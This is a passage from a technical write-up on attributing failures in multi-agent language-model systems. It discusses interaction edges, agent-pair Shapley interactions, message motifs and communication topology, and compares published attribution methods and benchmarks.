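Some of EDGE's gain on MAST may come from naming more categories. Recall rose for seven of the eight models and accuracy fell for seven. Precision also rose for six, so the extra answers were not simply noise, but with EDGE it was only 27–32%, about what random guessing would achieve. (A category that a model never names may count as zero precision, which would lower these averages.)

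A scoring rule can remove the incentive to list everything by making blind guesses worth nothing on average. If a true error earns one point and the share of true entries is p, each false entry should lose p/(1 − p) points. On MAST, where p is 0.305, the penalty is 0.44 points, and naming every category would score zero, the same as naming none. Each category should have its own penalty, because a single rate would still reward a judge for always naming the most common ones.

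## Answers that credit edges, agent pairs and message motifs

Repair sets and lists of errors can have several entries, but each is still one step by one agent. A failure can also depend on how a message passes between two agents, on how two agents' errors combine, or on an exchange that recurs across many runs. Attribution methods could record these as interaction edges, agent pairs and message motifs, respectively.

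### One message, two readers

An interaction edge is one agent's message as another agent receives and uses it. A message that two agents read therefore creates two edges, and one can be faulty without the other.

Suppose solver B works out how long a machine needs to process a batch and sends "45", meaning minutes, to solver C and aggregator D. C assumes minutes and books the machine for the right length of time, but D assumes hours and reports a delivery date almost two days late, so the run fails.

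An edge intervention changes what one recipient reads while the other recipients still see the original message. The table gives the result of each possible change, assuming nothing else varies between replays.

| Who reads "45 minutes" instead of "45" | Delivery date |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Wrong |
| C only | Wrong |
| D only | Right |
| C and D | Right |

The last row is an ordinary correction of B's step, which saves the run but does not show which recipient needed the clearer message. The middle rows show that it was D, because the edge from B to D passes the but-for test and the edge from B to C fails it.

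A developer given the label "B" would check B's figure and find that the batch does take 45 minutes. A developer given the label "D" would check D's arithmetic and find that it follows correctly from 45 hours. The label "B to D" points the developer to the handoff, where the missing unit is easy to see. The developer could then make B state a unit with every duration, or make D reject numbers without one.

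The edge label doesn't identify which agent made the mistake. D misread the message if the system's instructions specify minutes for all durations, but B broke the rule if they require senders to state units. As with checker E's silence, assigning fault requires a declared duty, but the developer can repair the handoff without assigning fault.

An answer that names one edge per run would still be a single label. If C had also assumed hours, and its booking alone would have ruined the run, the developer would have to correct both edges. The run would then have the same structure as the "sum" run, with edges instead of steps.

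### Graphs that end in one step

Several attribution methods already work with edges but do not return them.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which converts a log into a graph of subtasks, agents and steps. The graph's edges connect successive subtasks, agents that work together, and steps that use each other's data. For each subtask, a language model writes a checklist with a goal, preconditions, key evidence and acceptance criteria. Starting from the last subtask, CHIEF compares the run with these checklists to find suspect agents and steps. It then rules out steps that only passed an error along and errors that the agents later corrected. CHIEF reports the earliest decisive error as one agent and one step.

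The paper's opening example would suit an edge label better. One of the task's conditions is that a place be within a five-minute walk. The Orchestrator marks the constraints at step 14, WebSurfer overlooks them at step 16, and the violation leads to failure at step 19. Wang and colleagues say it is ambiguous whether the Orchestrator's omission or WebSurfer's negligence is responsible. The label "step 14 to step 16" would record where the condition was lost without forcing a choice between the two agents.

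BLADE, by Guo and colleagues, goes further and labels each edge. For every event in the log, it selects at most two earlier events that the event probably relied on. The model Jev then assigns each handoff one of nine labels, which cover faithful use of the source, breaches such as a misreading or the adoption of an unverified claim, and errors that the agent inherited or repaired. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart, and the next agent reads the result as Honolulu and Quincy. BLADE records that handoff, but it still returns a single step.

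Handoff verdicts are much more informative for injected errors than for natural ones. In the Magentic-One runs of Who&When Pro, where errors are injected, 59.5% of the decisions with a breach were the labelled step, compared with 9.8% of those without a finding. In Who&When, where errors are natural, the figures were 11.9% and 5.2%. An injected error probably stands out because it replaces a sound output with one that does not follow from its inputs.

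The figure for Who&When may be low because the other breaches are false alarms, or because they are real errors that the single label leaves out. The benchmark has only one label per run, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, use a hypergraph, in which one link can join several earlier steps to a later step that depends on all of them. Such a link could represent D's use of B's and C's figures together. HPFA works in three stages:

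1. It samples runs on the same question until it has one success and one failure.
2. It matches the steps that the two runs share and maps the dependencies between steps.
3. It works back from the successful answer to a step that both runs contain, then tries repairs where the failed run departs from the successful one. If none works, it moves further back.

HPFA outputs the number of one step and does not name an agent. Zhu and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest step whose correction can recover the outcome, and they treat later repairable steps as its consequences. Like the earliest-error rule, this definition does not fit B and C in the "match" run, who worked separately. The search can also stop at a later step than the definition requires, because it starts near the end and accepts the first repair that works. HPFA's tests cover mathematics, programming and privacy tasks.

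A limited search of recent papers found no attribution method scored on edges. Zheng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both measure accuracy on the agent and the step. The "Pair" score in *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026) covers an agent and a type of error, rather than two agents. The paper's graph connects neighbouring turns and turns by the same agent, so it does not record who read which message. EDGE, the method from Hou and colleagues, links categories of error rather than agents.

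### Faults between agents

Edges matter most when the fault lies in neither agent. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, created such faults by altering messages after the sender had finished them and before the receiver read them. They dropped some messages, delayed others past a deadline, replayed old ones, removed part of the content or corrupted it. The agents themselves stayed the same. The study covers over 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, with three models and three workflows:

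- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a decision agent.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
- **Flat:** the same chain as in the sequential workflow, but the decision agent also receives the worker's original evidence directly.

In the flat workflow, a fault in a message on its way to the verifier is an edge intervention, because the decision agent still reads the original message. The next table shows the success rate on website administration tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash when one message was lost. It includes only tasks that succeeded without a fault.

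| Workflow | Request to the worker lost | Tool result lost | Worker's evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The difference in the last column comes from the second route to the decision agent. Losing a tool result did less damage because the worker could often look again. In the sequential and hierarchical workflows, 82 of 110 runs obtained another table after the loss, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

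Losing one message is therefore a but-for cause of failure in some workflows but not in others. In a smaller experiment, all 18 flat runs succeeded when the fault affected only the worker's handoff, because a second route also carried the evidence. All 18 failed when the fault affected both routes.

Changing an agent's model was also a poor repair. Across 1,408 matched cases with a fault, it rescued 0.2–4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to a flat workflow rescued 19.3–27.0%. A developer who followed a label that named only the agent could easily have tried the less effective change.

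An edge label should also include the type of fault. In one test, 106 runs failed without protective measures. Resending lost messages and suppressing duplicates rescued 67.9% of them. Checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap between the two groups.

Zhou and colleagues found that the system continued without any immediate sign of trouble in 20.7% of the 8,335 failures for which they had complete detection records. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when the worker's evidence never arrived. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that had lost three required fields. A judge that read only what the worker wrote would see a complete message, so an edge-based method needs a log of what each agent received.

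In that run, the final answer matched the expected one, but the task still counted as failed because the required evidence was missing. Some of the damage therefore comes from the study's rule that an answer must be supported by delivered evidence. The researchers also chose where to inject the faults, so their results do not indicate how often such faults occur in deployed systems.

### What a pair adds

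An agent pair records whether two agents' errors need each other or substitute for each other. Shapley values do not contain this information.

Let v(S) be 1 if the run fails when the errors in S remain and all the others are corrected, and 0 if it succeeds. For two errors, B's Shapley value and the interaction between B and C are:

- φ(B) = ½[v(B) − v(∅)] + ½[v(B, C) − v(C)]
- I(B, C) = v(B, C) − v(B) − v(C) + v(∅)

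In the "match" run, neither error alone causes failure, so φ(B) = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. In the "sum" run, either error alone causes failure, so φ(B) = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. φ(C) is also ½ in both runs. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for "match" and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for "sum".

A positive interaction means that the errors do more damage together than separately, so correcting either one may be enough. A negative interaction means that their effects overlap, so the developer may have to correct both. The signs reverse if v measures success and S contains repairs instead of errors, so a pair label has to include the convention used.

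*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calculates a similar quantity and then divides it among the agents. The method works out which groups of agents supported each part of an output and assigns a coefficient to every group. For the errors in the "match" run, the coefficients are 0 for B, 0 for C and +1 for the two together. For the "sum" run they are 1, 1 and −1. Each agent's score is its own coefficient plus half of the joint one, so B and C each score ½ in both runs (0 + ½ and 1 − ½), even though the joint coefficient differs between the runs.

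With more than two errors, the result depends on which other errors are present. The Shapley interaction index averages the result over the possible sets of other errors, giving equal total weight to each set size. The table applies the index to examples from earlier sections.

| Run | Shapley values | Pair interactions |
|---|---|---|
| "match" | B ½, C ½ | +1 |
| "sum" | B ½, C ½ | −1 |
| "highest" | B ½, C ½ | −1 |
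| Three errors, (a and b) or c | a 1/6, b 1/6, c 2/3 | a and b +½, a and c −½, b and c −½ |
| Five solvers with the same wrong answer, majority rule | 1/5 each | 0 for every pair |
| Twenty small increases, by message | 1/20 each | 0 for every pair |
| Twenty small increases, by agent | B ½, C ½ | +1 |

In the three-error run, the positive sign correctly marks a and b as partners, and the negative signs correctly mark c as an alternative to each of them. The "highest" and "sum" runs get the same answer as each other, as they do with repair sets.

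The zeros for the five solvers are misleading. Two errors reinforce each other when exactly one other solver is wrong, because together they create a wrong majority, and they overlap when exactly two others are wrong. These effects cancel out, so the index is zero despite the interactions, in a run where the developer has to correct three solvers. The same happens with the twenty increases when each message counts separately.

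Grouping those messages by agent, which already gave a more useful answer for that run, yields +1. The positive sign means that the two agents' increases did harm only in combination.

### The cost of pairs and the choice of baseline

Measuring the interaction between two errors takes four configurations: both errors, each one alone, and neither. If outcomes vary between replays, each configuration needs many replays. With r replays per configuration, the standard error of the interaction can be as high as 1/√r. Keeping it to 0.1 could take 100 replays per configuration, or 400 for a single pair of errors.

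Averaging an error's effect over all subsets of the other errors takes much more computation, because five errors have 32 subsets and twenty have 1,048,576. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) therefore estimates Shapley values from a random sample of subsets, though for agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than language-model agents.

Jiang and colleagues avoid replays by having a language model read one run and trace which statements support which others. In a test with three agents that answered medical questions, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than the full calculation over every subset of agents, and the two rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.814. The method depends on the model's reading of the run, and the researchers do not claim that there is only one correct map of what supports what.

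The other difficulty is deciding what replaces an error that is absent. The calculations above replace it with the correct answer. Two alternatives give different results:

- **Silence.** If removing B's error means removing its message, D adds nothing to C's 75 in the "sum" run and reports 75. Removing C gives 50, and removing both gives 0. Every configuration fails, so both Shapley values and the interaction are zero.
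- **A new attempt.** Suppose a solver that tries again is wrong 20% of the time, independently, and always makes the same mistake. In the "match" run, v is 0.04 with neither original error, 0.2 with one and 1 with both. Each solver's value is 0.48 and the interaction is +0.64. In the "sum" run, v is 0.36 with neither and 1 otherwise. The values are 0.32 and the interaction is −0.64.

Silence is a poor baseline for a system that needs every agent's contribution, because it tests whether the system can do without the agent. A new attempt by the agent is closer to what the system would do. The correct answer is the best baseline if the developer wants to know which errors need correcting.

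### Motifs and how to count them

A message motif is a small ordered pattern of messages between roles that recurs across runs. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a team of agents was building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and they were accepted in the next review. This sequence of a request, a reply that ignores it, and an approval is a good candidate for a motif.

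A developer could count this motif as follows:

1. Replace the agents' names with their roles.
2. Give each message a type, such as request, reply that addresses the request, reply that ignores it, or approval.
3. Define the motif as a reviewer's request, then a tester's reply that ignores it, then a reviewer's approval, with no reply in between that addresses the request.
4. Record whether each run contains the motif at least once. Counting every occurrence would give long runs more weight.
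5. Compare the failure rates of runs with and without the motif.

The developer should define the motif before looking at the outcomes, or find it in half of the runs and test it on the other half. With five roles and four message types, there are 8,000 possible patterns of three messages. Testing each one at the 5% level would flag about 400 even if none of them affected the outcome.

The definition also assumes that agents have stable roles. *DIG to Heal* (2026) studies general-purpose agents without predefined roles and represents their activations and interactions as a graph that changes over time. It classifies failures by the structure of the collaboration, which may be a better starting point for such systems.

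### Why a motif can look harmful

A motif can be common in failed runs without causing any failures. In this invented data set of 200 runs, the motif appears mostly on hard tasks.

| Tasks | Runs with the motif that failed | Runs without it that failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 of 80 (60%) | 24 of 120 (20%) | 40 points |
| Hard | 45 of 60 (75%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 points |
| Easy | 3 of 20 (15%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 5 points |

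Across all runs, the motif seems to add 32 failures, since the 80 runs with it had 48 failures and would have had 16 at the 20% failure rate of runs without it. But 60 of those 80 runs were on hard tasks. At the failure rates for each difficulty in runs without the motif, the 80 runs would have had 42 failures on hard tasks and two on easy ones, or 44 in total. The motif accounts for at most four of the 48 failures, and a five-point difference in samples of this size could easily be chance.

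For the same reason, a motif is a poor label for an individual run. Even if the four extra failures are real, nobody could tell which four they are.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can hide a real effect. For example, an ignored request may lead to more rounds of discussion, so comparing only runs of equal length could remove part of the harm from the estimate. Developers can safely adjust for task difficulty if they measure it before the run.

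A pattern associated with failure in one system can also be associated with success in another. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) counted loops in the sequences of states that agents passed through. Failed runs of SWE-agent, the software-repair system, contained 2.17 times as many loops as successful ones. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, failed runs contained 0.65 times as many, perhaps because revisiting pages is a normal part of those tasks. The same analysis was impossible for Who&When, which has no successful runs.

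### Patterns in 3,211 failed discussions

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* provides more evidence on recurring exchanges. It covers 7,300 tasks in which several agents discussed a question over one or more rounds. Its taxonomy is based on the 3,211 wrong answers that followed more than one round. A language model summarised each discussion and proposed labels, which the researchers grouped into six broad categories. On a sample that people also labelled, the detailed automatic labels had an F1 of 0.84.

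In the same study, a model that was not given the outcomes labelled 500 successful discussions and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table compares these discussions with failed ones.

| Problem | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Reaching consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from errors | 37% | 94% |
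| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so a method that looks for mistakes by individual agents would miss most of the difference. But the last rows partly restate the outcome, because agents that keep a wrong framing to the end will usually give a wrong answer.

The order of events is more informative. After agreeing too early, agents ignored a tool result in 11.6% of discussions, 2.79 times the rate in comparable discussions without early agreement. The reverse order was much more common, at 70.7%, but this was only 1.37 times the comparison rate because early agreement is common after almost any event. The researchers say these relationships do not establish causality.

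They also compared system designs on the same questions, changing one feature at a time. Giving agents access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, and early agreement became less common. Adding a hierarchy made agents switch back and forth between answers less often but did not reduce failures overall, so a developer who treated the switching as the cause would have reduced it without making the system fail less.

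### Topology and type of failure

A system's communication topology, meaning which agents send messages to which others, limits the motifs that can occur. Liu and colleagues found a strong association between topology and type of failure in 851 runs that already had MAST labels (χ² = 409.9, p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰).

Each topology in this data set comes from a single framework. All 256 layered runs are from ChatDev, all 165 centralised runs from Magentic-One, and all 430 runs with a shared message pool from MetaGPT. The association could therefore come from the frameworks' prompts, models or tasks rather than their topologies. The p-value is also valid only if each run contributes one observation, but a run can have several failure labels.

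Liu and colleagues use the association in a diagnostic tool called MAScope. A language model first infers the topology from the log. A second model receives the topology, its usual failure rates and a short description of its typical problems, then predicts which of MAST's 14 failure modes occurred. Supplying the true topology raised the average F1 of a small model from 0.173 to 0.350 and that of a larger model, GPT-5.4, from 0.372 to 0.399.

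In these runs, each topology's failure rates are also the failure rates of one framework, so the small model may have learned mainly what usually goes wrong in ChatDev or MetaGPT. On another collection, with injected faults in other frameworks, scores rose much less, from 0.304 to 0.321 and from 0.320 to 0.356, which is weak evidence that topology itself helps. MAScope returns types of failure, so a developer would still have to find the messages responsible.

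### Labels, tests and repairs for each unit

The table sets out what each unit would need before anyone could use it as the answer in a benchmark.

| Unit | Label | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Sending step, receiving step and type of fault: lost, incomplete, altered or misread | Change what this recipient reads and leave the other recipients' copies alone | Stricter message format, a check on receipt, resending, or a second route |
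| Agent pair | Two agents, the sign of their interaction and the baseline | Replay with both errors, each one alone, and neither | Correct either agent if positive and both if negative, or change how the system combines their results |
| Motif | Roles, message types and order, with the list of runs that contain it | Break the pattern in randomly chosen runs on the same tasks and compare failure rates | Change the rule or instruction that allows the pattern |

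Edge labels would be the easiest to produce in large numbers. Zhou and colleagues applied 15,882 faults and recorded which message each one affected. The runs that failed could serve as a benchmark, much as injected errors do in Who&When Pro. It would not cover misreadings like D's, because the faults change the messages, not the agents that read them. Labeling misreadings would require annotators who can see every agent's inputs.

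Edges would be harder to score than steps. A run of 50 steps has 1,225 possible edges from an earlier step to a later one. A judge that answered "B to C" in the unit mix-up would have named the right sender but the wrong reader, and the score should reflect that. If several edges are at fault, the benchmark could score the answer with the overlap measure for repair sets.

Crediting a pair of agents requires runs in which someone has tested both corrections separately and together. The simulated cases for Graph-Constrained Joint Replay have this form, although they contain corrupted messages instead of natural mistakes. Annotators could not determine the sign of an interaction just by reading a log, because the "match" and "sum" runs differ in what would have happened after a correction.

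Attributing failures to motifs requires enough successful and failed runs on comparable tasks. The test in the table also requires a live system, because a log cannot show what the agents would have done if the reviewer had refused to approve an unrelated test.
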